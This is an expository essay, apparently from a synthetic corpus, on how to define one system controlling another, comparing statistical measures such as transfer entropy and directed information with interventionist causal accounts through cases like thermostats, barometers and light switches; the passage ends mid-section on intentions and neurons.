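# What it means for one system to control another: causal and informational definitions

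## What a definition of control has to explain

Control is a relation between two systems in which one directs what the other does. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, a driver controls a car, and a general, at least in principle, controls an army. Engineers have a mature theory of how to build devices that control things. Philosophers of causation study the broader relation of one event depending on another, and information theorists measure how strong such a dependence is. The question of what has to be true for one system to control another's behaviour doesn't belong to any one of these fields. Their answers agree about the thermostat but differ in harder cases, such as whether a person's choice can control the guess of someone who has already predicted it, or whether a language model controls the text it outputs.

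The *controller* is the system that supposedly controls another system, the *target*. The controller's *internal state*, C, consists of the values of the variables inside it at a given time, excluding its inputs and outputs. The target's state is X before the controller acts and X′ afterwards. For a thermostat, C is the position of its switch, X is the current temperature of the room, and X′ is the temperature a few minutes later.

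### Four candidate definitions

In *Control* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, asked what determines the directions in which a mind pushes the world. He found that he needed a concept of control that he could not define. He offered four attempts at a definition, in which an "element" is any part of a mind or of some other system.

1. One element makes another element do something.
2. One element determines the behaviour of an assembly of elements, or the outcome of that behaviour. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether it does so counterfactually, evidentially, causally or logically.
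3. One element modifies the state of another, or replaces it with a similar one.
4. An element selects something according to a criterion.

He was not satisfied with any of them. They depend entirely on the verbs "makes", "determines", "modifies" and "selects", each of which is about as obscure as "control" itself. Someone who knows what it means for a desire to make a person walk somewhere already understands most of what control is.

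Benson-Tilsen declines the obvious repair, which is to define the verbs causally. His example is a person who says that a desire for ice cream is controlling where they walk. The person is partly explaining that they are taking this path because they are choosing actions that lead to ice cream, and this path does. Explanations need not be causal, so he thinks a purely causal definition would leave out some of what the word covers. If control is whatever explains a behaviour, logical and evidential relations might count as control, but if it is a kind of causing, they do not, and we still have to find out which kind.

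Benson-Tilsen also avoids defining control by its outcomes. If we replaced an agent's goals with entirely different ones, the new agent would bring about different outcomes, but its decision-making machinery would be organised in the same way. He wants to call that machinery a controller of both agents' thoughts and actions, and a definition based only on outcomes would not identify it as one.

### Four test cases

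Because the definition of control is contested, proposed definitions should be tested against cases. The thermostat is the easy case, and any definition under which it does not control a room's temperature is wrong. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control Systems are Ubiquitous* treats that step, measuring a system's state and feeding it back, as central to control.

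Richard Kennaway replied to Benson-Tilsen's post with a rival definition, that control is holding a variable near a chosen value against disturbance, and gave the example of an avalanche that flattens a village. The avalanche has an enormous effect on the village, but most people would hesitate to call this control. Kennaway's reason is that the avalanche would have run the same course if the village hadn't been there. The scale of the damage doesn't decide the matter. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control* (1996), the cyberneticians Turchin, Heylighen, Joslyn and Bollen allow a controller to change its target in any way, including destroying it. But they also require the target to influence the controller, which forms some representation of the target and acts on it. The avalanche doesn't meet this requirement because the village has no such influence on it.

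In the third case, a barometer has no influence on the storm it predicts. When the air pressure in a region drops far enough, the mercury in the barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The example is from Richard Jeffrey (1969) and is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. The barometer's reading is excellent evidence about the storm, but as Papineau (1978) put the common intuition, the rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen. A definition of control has to distinguish evidence from influence, or it will count the barometer as controlling the weather.

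The last case is useful because it is disputed. Someone receives a message and changes their beliefs in the way that good reasoning requires. Does the message, or its sender, control them? Benson-Tilsen notes that some of his definitions imply that the message does, which he finds a little counterintuitive but possibly right. In Klaus Krippendorff's definition, from the glossary version of Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, any one-way communication involves control of the receiver by the sender, because it conditions what the receiver does. In Michael Arbib's definition, from the same glossary, control means choosing a system's inputs to bring its state or outputs close to something desired. Under Arbib's definition, the sender's purpose matters. A lie chosen to produce a certain belief might well control its listeners, but a weather report read out to nobody in particular would not.

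In *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands*, Turchin (1991) says that a controller receives statements from its target and sends commands to it. When someone states a plain fact, the listener is therefore doing half of what a controller does, and the speaker is doing half of what a target does. This nearly reverses Krippendorff's answer. A definition of control need not match any particular intuition about this case, but it should make clear what the disagreement depends on.

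Benson-Tilsen's four attempts at a definition fail to sort even the easy cases. The avalanche makes the village do something and modifies its state, so it counts as control under the first and third definitions. If "determines" can mean "determines evidentially", the barometer comes close to counting under the second. The fourth, selection by a criterion, does better because neither the avalanche nor the barometer selects anything. In the message case, though, the listener selects a belief by a criterion, so it is unclear what the fourth definition implies about the sender.

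### Tools for saying it precisely

The more exact definitions use a few ideas from probability, information theory and the study of causation. A *random variable* is a quantity that can take any of several values, each with some probability, like the roll of a die. A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. The probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but it is 1/3 given that the roll is even.

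*Entropy* measures how uncertain a random variable is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. The number has a practical meaning: a code that spends one binary digit on the commonest letter, two on the next and three on each of the others uses 1.75 digits per letter on average, and no code can do better.

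*Mutual information*, I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

Here H(A | B) is the *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known.

Suppose the controller's state C is a fair bit, 0 or 1, and the target's later state X′ is a copy of it that comes out wrong 10% of the time. Before anyone looks at the copy, the uncertainty about C is 1 bit. Someone who sees that the copy is a 1 knows that C was a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1, and the same holds with the digits swapped. The remaining uncertainty is

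H(C | X′) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so that I(C;X′) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A 10% error rate destroys almost half of the information in a binary signal, not a tenth, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors. If a line is so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input, half the symbols are still right by chance. Subtracting errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the line transmits no information.

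Mutual information is symmetric. C carries exactly as much information about X′ as X′ carries about C, so the amount alone cannot show which system is the controller. Nor does it measure whether X′ does what C specifies. A copy that is wrong 90% of the time also shares 0.53 bits with the original, since anyone who knows about the fault can flip it to get one that is right 90% of the time.

*Conditional mutual information*, I(A;B | K), is the information that A and B share once a third variable K is known. It can be larger than the unconditional mutual information, I(A;B). Consider a lamp with a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. Let the lamp's earlier state X be on or off with equal probability, let C, whether someone presses the button, be an independent coin flip, and let X′ be the lamp's later state. An observer who knows only whether the button was pressed has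 no information about whether the lamp is now lit, so I(C;X′) = 0 even though the button affects the lamp. An observer who also knows the earlier state can work out the later one, so I(C;X′ | X) = 1 bit.

All of these quantities describe patterns in data. A *causal graph* adds a claim about what causes the patterns. It is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In Jeffrey's case, one arrow runs from air pressure to the barometer and another from air pressure to the storm, with none between the barometer and the storm. The thermostat's switch and the temperature affect each other, so a graph with one point for each would contain a circle. Using a separate variable for each time avoids the circle. The temperature at noon affects the switch at noon, which affects the temperature at five past.

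Air pressure here is a *common cause*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even though neither acts on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010) gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but nearly always together. Most people would suspect a shared source underground. Hans Reichenbach formulated this reasoning as a precise principle in 1956, though it seems to have exceptions.

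An example with invented numbers shows how much information two effects of a common cause can share. Suppose the pressure is low on half of all days. The barometer misreports the pressure on 10% of days, and the weather departs from it on 10% (no storm despite low pressure, or a storm despite high), independently of the barometer's errors. The reading and the weather then match on 82% of days (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). By the same arithmetic as for the copied bit, they share about 0.32 bits, but they share none once the pressure is known.

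An *intervention*, written do(A=a), sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Intervening on the barometer means fixing the needle by hand, which erases the arrow leading into it in the graph. With the numbers above, the probability of a storm is 0.82 given a low reading, but only 0.5, the same as on any other day, if someone has forced the reading low. Judea Pearl and James Woodward each built an account of causation on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contrasts their approach with an earlier one by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who started from the free action of an agent, and judges free action an inadequate foundation. This matters for a theory of control because a causal definition of control would risk being circular if causation had to be explained through what agents can freely do.

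### Whether, how much, and whether only possibly

The test cases concern whether there is control at all. A definition can settle that and still leave open how much there is, and "how much" can mean several things. Benson-Tilsen imagines a room with the thermostat set to 90°F and an air conditioner running in the window. The room still gets hot. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but it makes the furnace run noticeably harder, and a stronger air conditioner would make it run harder still. He calls the size of this second effect the *amplitude* of control.

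The amounts also don't have to add up to a fixed total. Two people who throw rocks at a window at the same moment both cause it to break, and assigning half the breakage to each is not useful. Measuring in bits doesn't solve this problem, because bits measure how finely one variable discriminates among the values of another, not the size of the effect. The choice between opening a dam and leaving it shut carries at most one bit, however many houses stand below it.

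A system can have the ability to control another without exercising it. For a noisy copier like the one above, MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives 0.53 bits as the *capacity*, the most it can carry per symbol under any pattern of use. A sender that sends 0 and 1 equally often reaches that maximum. If the sender always sends a 1, there is no uncertainty about the original to remove, so the original and the copy share 0 bits. The capacity is still 0.53 bits, and sending a 0 would still change what usually comes out. Shannon similarly distinguished the maximum rate of a teletype channel from the rate at which a given source uses it.

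Benson-Tilsen's version of the distinction is *ambition*, his term for how far some control would push the world if nothing opposed it. Suppose that on a mild afternoon a room stays at the right temperature by itself, so the thermostat's switch never moves and C carries no information about anything. People who agree about everything that happened in the room can still disagree about whether the thermostat controlled it. Some will say it did so all afternoon, because it would have turned on the heating if someone had left a window open. Others will say that it had nothing to do and did nothing.

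## Statistical dependence: predicting one system's behaviour from another's state

The weakest definition of control asks only for prediction. System A controls system B, given some background knowledge K, if A's internal state carries information about B's behaviour that K does not already supply:

I(C;X′ | K) > 0.

On the mild afternoon when the thermostat's switch never moved, C had only one value, so this quantity was zero and the thermostat controlled nothing under this definition. The definition is about as broad as Krippendorff's, which counts any one-way communication as control.

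K often has to include the target's earlier state X, as it did for the lamp with one button. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* models a controller with a table that gives, for each controller state, the probability that the target goes from one given state to another. When K is just X, the definition requires that, for at least one target state, two controller states that each sometimes occur with it give different probabilities for the target's next state.

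An observer can apply this definition to existing records without intervening in either system, which is useful for studying brains and economies, where experiments are hard. The definition covers any kind of dependence, not just cases where one quantity rises steadily with another. It gives the amount of dependence in bits, as well as whether there is any.

### Where prediction and control come apart

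The barometer passes the test because its reading and the weather share 0.32 bits of mutual information, using the invented numbers from earlier. This drops to zero only when K includes the air pressure. By this test, then, whether the barometer controls the storm depends on what the observer has measured, which can't be right.

Mutual information is also symmetric, with or without K. If it measured control, and the thermostat's switch shared half a bit with the later temperature, the room would control the thermostat exactly as much as the thermostat controls the room. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, similarly object that correlation, as used in turbulence research, lacks the direction that a causal relation needs. The symmetry may be acceptable for the thermostat, since the room does affect it, but it gives the wrong result for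 an avalanche that hits a village, because the ruins are good evidence about the avalanche's size but did not control it.

Adding more to K removes the barometer's false result, but it can create others. Suppose two pumps in different towns each run half the time, at random and independently. A light at head office is on whenever at least one pump is running. An engineer who sees that the light is on, and then hears that the first pump has stopped, can conclude that the second is running. The pumps' states share no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits on average given the state of the light. The light is a common effect of the two pumps, and an observer who includes it in K will falsely find that each pump controls the other.

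The natural rule is to include common causes in K and leave out common effects. But applying this rule requires a causal graph, and the definition was attractive because it seemed to require only data.

The definition can also miss a real controller. Suppose a thermostat's switch depends only on the room's present temperature. X then determines C, so C adds no information about X′ once X is known, and I(C;X′ | X) = 0. The definition detects the lamp's button only if K includes the target's earlier state, but including that state makes it miss this thermostat.

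### Using the order of time

Causes come before their effects, so an obvious repair is to ask whether the controller's past helps to predict the target's future. The economist Clive Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed testable definitions of causality and feedback along these lines. In the probabilistic form given by Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, C does *not* Granger-cause X if, at every time t,

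P(X at t | past of X, past of Z, past of C) = P(X at t | past of X, past of Z),

where Z stands for everything else the observer has recorded. In practice, as *Granger causality* notes, researchers usually test whether dropping a set of variables makes their models fit the remaining ones worse.

*Transfer entropy* turns this into an amount. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined it for any number of past steps. With one step of memory it is

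T(C→X) = H(X′ | X) − H(X′ | X, C) = I(C;X′ | X).

This is the weakest definition with K set to the target's own past. It is no longer symmetric, because T(C→X) is about predicting the target's next state and T(X→C) is about predicting the controller's.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on simulated chains of chaotic elements in which each element influenced only the next. In one chain of 100 elements, with each state recorded as one of two values, neighbouring elements had no mutual information, even when he allowed for a time delay. The transfer entropy was positive in the direction of influence and zero, within error, in the opposite direction. In another chain, at one particular strength of influence, the elements settled into a repeating pattern. Neighbours then had 1 bit of mutual information, but no new information was passing between them, so the transfer entropy was correctly zero.

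*Directed information* applies the same idea to whole histories. James Massey defined it in 1990 as

I(Cⁿ→Xⁿ) = Σ I(Cⁱ; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n, and a superscript means the whole sequence up to that step. As *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) points out, it is a running total of terms much like transfer entropy, so it keeps growing as the record gets longer. It also counts what the controller's state reveals about the target at the same step, which transfer entropy leaves out. Massey showed that the mutual information between two histories splits exactly into a part for each direction:

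I(Cⁿ;Xⁿ) = I(Cⁿ→Xⁿ) + I(Xⁿ⁻¹→Cⁿ).

Although the total is symmetric, the two parts can be very unequal. Hans Marko, whose earlier work Massey adapted, had used similar quantities to analyse the sequence of actions of two monkeys. In a pattern he called "dictator" behaviour, one monkey's actions were harder to predict from the pair's shared history than the other's were, and they also carried more information about the other's next action.

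### What time order does not repair

A barometer falls before a storm arrives. If the weather on different days is independent, past storms don't help predict the next one, but the transfer entropy from the morning's reading to the afternoon's weather is still 0.32 bits. In the other direction it is zero. Transfer entropy makes this case worse, because the barometer now looks like a one-way controller of the weather. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, describes Granger causality as predictive rather than interventional because a common driver can make one series change before another even when the first has no effect on the second.

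In recordings from a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea, Schreiber found a stronger flow of information from heart rate to breathing than the reverse over a wide range of scales, but he noted that both could be responding to an external trigger. An observer who has recorded the trigger can condition on it. Granger suggested that when two variables seem to cause each other instantaneously, the reason is often similar, in that the analysis considered too narrow a class of candidate causes.

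According to Tsur and colleagues, the directed information per step from a source of tips to a series of races is the amount by which the tips raise the growth rate of a gambler's wealth. Someone who checks the barometer before betting on storms each day would multiply their money by an extra factor of about 1.25 a day (2 to the power 0.32), whether or not the barometer caused the storms.

In another example from Tsur and colleagues, X is a sequence of fair coin flips and Y, at each step, equals the *next* flip. Over n steps, the directed information from Y to X is n − 1 bits, and from X to Y it is zero. Suppose the flips were made yesterday and someone is playing back a recording of them, while an assistant with a copy announces each flip just before it plays. The assistant has no effect on the recording, but all the directed information runs from the assistant to the recording. The same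 happens whenever a good predictor makes its guess before the agent it is predicting acts.

The thermostat does badly too. If its switch depends only on the temperature, the transfer entropy from the thermostat to the room is zero, by the argument given above. The transfer entropy from the room to the thermostat will usually be positive, because the exact temperature helps to predict when the switch will next change. Taken as a measure of control, transfer entropy gets the easiest case backwards. A faulty thermostat that sometimes switched at random would score higher than a reliable one. (A good regulator can also leave little correlation for any statistical measure to find, for a different reason that belongs with the theory of regulation.)

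### One bit from two sources

The best-known objection to transfer entropy concerns its interpretation even when there is no hidden common cause. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, built it on the *exclusive or*, written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Their example has the same structure as the lamp. Let X be 1 when the lamp is lit and C be 1 when someone presses the button, with C a fresh coin flip each minute. Then

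X′ = X ⊕ C.

As before, I(C;X′ | X) = 1 bit and I(C;X′) = 0. The transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is therefore 1 bit, although C alone does not help predict X′.

The calculation can just as well start from the button. Someone who knows C and then learns X also gains 1 bit about X′, which suggests that the information comes from the lamp's own past. The button and the lamp's past can't each supply a whole bit, because the lamp's next state has only 1 bit of entropy. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both together and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to the button. They argue that conditioning on X can add information that C carries only in combination with X, as well as subtract X's own contribution.

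This seems right as a criticism of the word "flow", but it is a weaker objection to the idea that the button controls the lamp. The full bit reflects the fact that every press changes what the lamp does. The zero is also informative, since someone who presses without looking cannot choose whether the lamp ends up on or off. Which figure matters depends on whether control means making a difference or choosing the result.

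The problem gets harder with two controllers. James and colleagues' other example works like a staircase light with a switch at each end of the stairs. The light is on when the switches are in different positions. If Alice and Bob each set one switch at random every minute, the transfer entropy from either switch to the light is zero, although the two switches together determine its state. Conditioning on the other switch raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit, so the two add up to 2 bits, even though the light has only 1 bit of entropy.

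### Shared, unique and joint information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to account for cases like these, called *partial information decomposition*. It divides what two sources, A and B, reveal about an outcome into four parts:

- *redundant* information, R, which either source provides by itself
- *unique* information, U_A, which only A provides
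- *unique* information, U_B, which only B provides
- *synergistic* information, S, which is available only from A and B together.

The parts are related to ordinary mutual information by

I(X′;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S,
I(X′;A) = R + U_A,
I(X′;A | B) = U_A + S.

Conditioning on B removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information. Transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, so it is the sum of the controller's unique information and the synergy between the controller and that past, though in the lamp example only the synergy is nonzero.

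These equations show why there is no simple way to divide control between two controllers. One method credits each controller with what it reveals alone, and another credits each with what it adds once the other is known. The table gives the results of both methods, in bits, for four cases in which Alice and Bob have interchangeable roles, so Bob's figures equal Alice's. In the third case, Alice's button sends a lift up and Bob's sends it down, and each minute it is equally likely that only Alice presses, only Bob presses, or neither does.

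| Case | Both together | Alice alone | Alice, given Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob always sends the same command as Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staircase light with two switches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lift with an up button and a down button | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Alice and Bob each switch their own lamp | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The shares add up to the total only in the last row. In the first row, they come to 2 bits by one method and 0 by the other, so either Alice and Bob each control everything or neither controls anything. Williams and Beer work through an example with the same structure as the lift and find 0.58 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit unique to each source and a third of a bit of synergy. Even with this complete decomposition, only the unique parts clearly belong to one person. More than half of the information belongs to the pair, and any rule for splitting it would be a convention.

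The decomposition also isn't settled. For two sources, the observable quantities give three equations (one for each source alone and one for the pair) in four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts independently. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each possible outcome, the information from whichever source provides less about it, and then averaging over the outcomes. This measure compares how much information the sources provide, regardless of whether it is the same information. In the case of the separate lamps, Alice's switch provides 1 bit about every combined state of the two lamps, and so does Bob's. The formula therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, although each person has their own lamp.

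*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric replacement. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that another set of definitions, based on the value of information for making decisions, can't be extended beyond two sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without some of the parts becoming negative. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites more than a dozen papers that propose, refine or estimate such quantities. None is generally accepted yet, so "the information that only this controller provides" has no agreed value outside the simplest cases.

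### Later measures of information flow

James and colleagues suggested that unique information might be the right measure of information flow, if someone could quantify it properly. Intrinsic transfer entropy, which James, Zakirov and Crutchfield introduced in 2017, is a step toward such a measure because it excludes synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) calculates both intrinsic and ordinary transfer entropy for spiral waves to check for synergy. If the two values agree, the ordinary transfer entropy contains none.

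*Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (2015) derives information flow from a system's dynamics by tracking how the entropy of each component changes over time. This is more principled than proposing a formula and testing it on examples. But someone who has the system's true equations can see which components appear in which equations, and so already knows most of what the barometer case leaves open. Lozano-Durán and Arranz also start from a system's dynamics, and base causality on the information needed to know a variable's future completely.

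Refining the formula cannot make up for missing knowledge of the causes. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) describes transfer entropy as a measure of observed conditional correlation, not of direct effect, and the same is true of anything calculated from records alone. In a hypothetical world, barometers could cause storms while low readings and storms occurred together exactly as often, and in the same order, as in ours. Every quantity calculated from the readings and the storms, including every part of every decomposition, would have the same value in both worlds. Forcing the needle down by hand would distinguish them, because it would make a storm more likely only in the hypothetical world.

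## Dependence under intervention: setting the controller's state from outside

The causal definition of control makes forcing the needle the general test. One system controls another to the extent that the probabilities of the target's behaviour change when someone sets the controller's internal state from outside. The controller has at least some control if, for two of its states c₁ and c₂,

P(X′ | do(C=c₁)) ≠ P(X′ | do(C=c₂)).

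If someone forces a thermostat's switch on, the room ends up warmer than if they force it off. The thermostat therefore controls the room, even when its switch depends only on the temperature, the case where transfer entropy was zero.

### What counts as setting a state

Pearl models a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives a variable in terms of its direct causes and an error term for whatever the model leaves out. He treats each equation as a separate mechanism that can be disrupted without disturbing the others. The operation do(C=c) replaces the equation for C with the constant c and leaves the rest unchanged. Pearl defines the causal effect of C=c on X′ as the probabilities of X′ in the altered system.

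Woodward instead puts conditions on whatever does the setting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, a process I is an intervention on C with respect to X′ if:

1. I alone fixes C, overriding its usual causes.
2. I does not affect X′ by any route that bypasses C.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects X′ by a route that bypasses C.
4. I leaves the other causes of X′ as they were, apart from any that lie between C and X′.

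If an experimenter looks up the air pressure and turns a barometer's needle to match, the needle will still predict storms, even though the experimenter set it freely. The third condition rules this out. The second rules out a drug trial in which the pills have no effect, but patients recover because someone gave them a pill. An intervention doesn't have to involve a person. A power surge that closes a thermostat's switch counts as one if it meets the conditions.

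These conditions use the word "cause", so we can't use them to explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. But an experimenter can check that they hold without already knowing whether C affects X′, and then see whether X′ changes.

In *Causal Explanation in Biology*, the philosopher of science Lauren Ross writes that Woodward's account captures causation in terms of control, with causes as handles on their effects. In her version, X causes Y if there are *some* background circumstances in which an intervention on X alone would change Y or its probabilities. This condition is too weak to define control. An unplugged thermostat meets it, because it would affect the room if someone plugged it in, but it controls nothing now. For X to control Y, an intervention on X has to change Y or its probabilities in the circumstances we are asking about.

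### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, turned the causal definition into an amount. Their *information flow* from C to X′ is

I(C→X′) = Σ p(c) Σ p(x′ | do(c)) log₂ [ p(x′ | do(c)) / Σ p(c*) p(x′ | do(c*)) ],

where the first sum runs over the controller's states c, the second over the target's states x′, and the one in the denominator over the controller's states again, written c*. The denominator is the probability of x′ averaged over all the settings of C. The formula therefore measures how far the result of each setting departs from the average result. It gives the mutual information that an experimenter would find by setting C at random, with probabilities p(c). As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes, taking the interventions out of the formula gives back ordinary mutual information.

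One of Ay and Polani's examples has the structure of the barometer. Suppose the pressure is low on half of all days, and low pressure always produces both a low reading and a storm, while high pressure produces neither. Someone who watches the barometer can predict every storm, so the reading and the weather share 1 bit. But the probability of a storm is 1/2 whether someone forces the needle low or high. Every ratio in the formula is then 1, with logarithm 0, so the information flow from the reading to the storm is zero. The flow from the pressure to the storm is 1 bit. With the noisier barometer used earlier, the observed 0.32 bits also fall to zero under intervention, and no one has to decide which background variables to include in K.

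Ay and Polani also compare two systems that no observer could tell apart. In both, two devices, one showing 0 and the other 1, swap values at every step. Each device copies the other in the first system and flips its own value in the second. Transfer entropy is zero in both systems, but the information flow is 1 bit in the first and zero in the second.

The measure has a conditional version, in which the experimenter intervenes to hold some other variables fixed while varying C. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, headquarters sends the same order, 0 or 1 at random, to Alice and Bob, who both pass it on to a crew. One crew obeys Alice and ignores Bob. A second crew obeys the order when Alice and Bob agree and tosses a coin when they don't. Alice and Bob never disagree, so the two crews' records look identical. But when the experimenter holds Bob's order fixed and varies Alice's, the flow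 from Alice to the crew is 1 bit in the first case and only 0.31 bits in the second. Alice's control over the second crew depends on Bob passing on the same order, which can't be detected from the records because he always has.

### Switches and dials

A controller can affect a system without having fine control over it. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses fine control under the name *specificity* and connects it to David Lewis's idea of influence, which is roughly the extent to which different changes to the cause produce different changes in the effect. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring specificity as the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect.

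An on-off light switch, set each way half the time, can pass at most 1 bit to the lamp. A dial with sixteen equally likely positions, each giving a different brightness, passes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the lower eight positions turned the lamp off and the upper eight turned it fully on, the dial would pass only 1 bit.

Griffiths and colleagues applied their measure to a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, comparing coding DNA with other factors. The presence of the copying machinery acts like the switch, since the cell makes no RNA without it. The DNA sequence acts more like the dial, because different sequences produce different RNA.

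### The choice of interventions

The number of bits depends on p(c), which the causal relation itself does not fix. Suppose the owner of the sixteen-position dial leaves it at one setting 90% of the time and uses the other fifteen equally often. The flow drops from 4 bits to 0.86, less than the 1 bit from an ordinary switch set each way half the time. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

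If p(c) is the distribution of states the controller actually takes, the thermostat whose switch never moved on the mild afternoon again scores zero, even though forcing the switch on would have heated the room. Ay and Polani say they measure the "visible" contribution of a causal effect.

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) raises a sharper objection by showing that interventions alone don't remove the dilemma that the lamp's button and the thermostat posed for mutual information. Information flow doesn't detect the button's influence unless the experimenter holds the lamp's earlier state fixed, but holding the earlier temperature fixed prevents it from detecting the thermostat's influence. In the paper's own example, as one cause copies another more faithfully, the measured flow from the copy to the effect falls towards zero, even though the two causes still produce the effect in the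 same way.

The best reply is to separate whether there is control from how much there is. Whether there is control doesn't depend on p(c), because at any given temperature, forcing the switch on has a different result from forcing it off. To measure the amount, an experimenter can choose p(c) without regard to what the controller normally does. If the experimenter holds the earlier temperature fixed and sets the switch by tossing a coin, the thermostat gets a positive score, and so does the lamp's button when it is set the same way. Giving every setting equal weight shows how finely a controller could steer, while using the controller's normal distribution shows how much of the target's variation it accounts for. Both are reasonable measures, but a figure in bits is informative only if the distribution that produced it is stated.

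### Two controllers, either of which would do

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a switch, and a lamp lights if either switch is closed. Both are closed. If Alice opened her switch, the lamp would stay on because Bob's is still closed, and the same is true if only Bob opened his. By the simple test of changing one switch at a time, neither makes a difference, yet the lamp is on only because of them. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

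In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock discuss a forest fire that starts when an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes. Either alone would have burned the forest down. They use Halpern and Pearl's definition of *actual causation*, meaning what caused what on a particular occasion. The definition tests for dependence under certain contingencies. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the lightning.

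Allowing contingencies that never happened led to counterexamples, so Halpern tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The modified version lets us hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. When either a match or lightning would have been enough to start a forest fire and both occurred, we can't assume that the lightning didn't strike, so the cause is the match and the lightning together. If the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself. The new definition therefore distinguishes two situations that the older ones treated alike. The change may be smaller than it looks, because *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports Halpern's suggestion that any part of a cause should also count as a cause, and finds that the old and new definitions then give different results in only three of the examples it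 compares.

Holding variables at their actual values also reveals dependence that a backup would hide. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gunman shoots the victim while a second stands ready to shoot if the first doesn't. The death doesn't depend on the first gunman in the ordinary way, since the victim would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed that the second gunman didn't shoot, the death does depend on the first. Similarly, when geneticists suspect that one group of genes is compensating for another, they disable the backup and then vary the genes they are studying.

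For control, the modified verdict seems more useful. Turning the lamp off requires opening both switches, so the pair controls it. On her own, Alice can guarantee that the lamp is lit but can't turn it off while Bob's switch is closed, so she has control in only one direction. Whether she controls the lamp depends on what Bob is doing, or what he would do in response.

### States that nobody can change alone

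An intervention is supposed to change the effect only by changing the cause, but this may not be possible in real systems. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but moving the moon might require moving some other massive body, whose own gravity would act on the tides directly and so violate the second condition. Woodward replies that we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed, and that this is enough to make the causal claim true.

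The reply works less well for minds. To know whether a desire for coffee controls where a person walks, we have to imagine removing the desire without changing their tiredness or their plans for the morning. For the moon, we can use a precise theory to work out what would follow, but we have no comparable theory of desires. There may be no definite answer to where the person would walk without the desire, and in that case there is also no definite answer to whether the desire controls where they walk.

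Setting variables in the model by fiat, as Pearl's formalism allows, ignores the problem and seems to count too many relations as control. For example, physicists can prepare pairs of entangled particles whose spins are linked by a conservation law, so setting one spin in the equations changes the other. But physicists commonly take quantum theory to rule out using one particle to manipulate the other, and most deny that the relation is causal. A theory of control should agree with them, because one system doesn't control another if, even in principle, it can't be used to change it.

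A *soft* intervention adds an independent push to a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes, as when an experimenter gives people random amounts of extra income on top of their wages. Soft interventions are sometimes possible where hard ones are not, but their results are harder to quantify. Ay and Polani compare the method to putting dye in a river. A little dye can reveal how the undisturbed water flows because flows of water add up, unlike flows of information. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) also questions how far any measure based on intervention describes the undisturbed system, and proposes a measure of causal flow that needs no interventions.

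### The neurons or the intention

An intention can't change unless some neurons change too. So when a person reaches for a cup, does the intention control the arm, or do the neurons that realise it?

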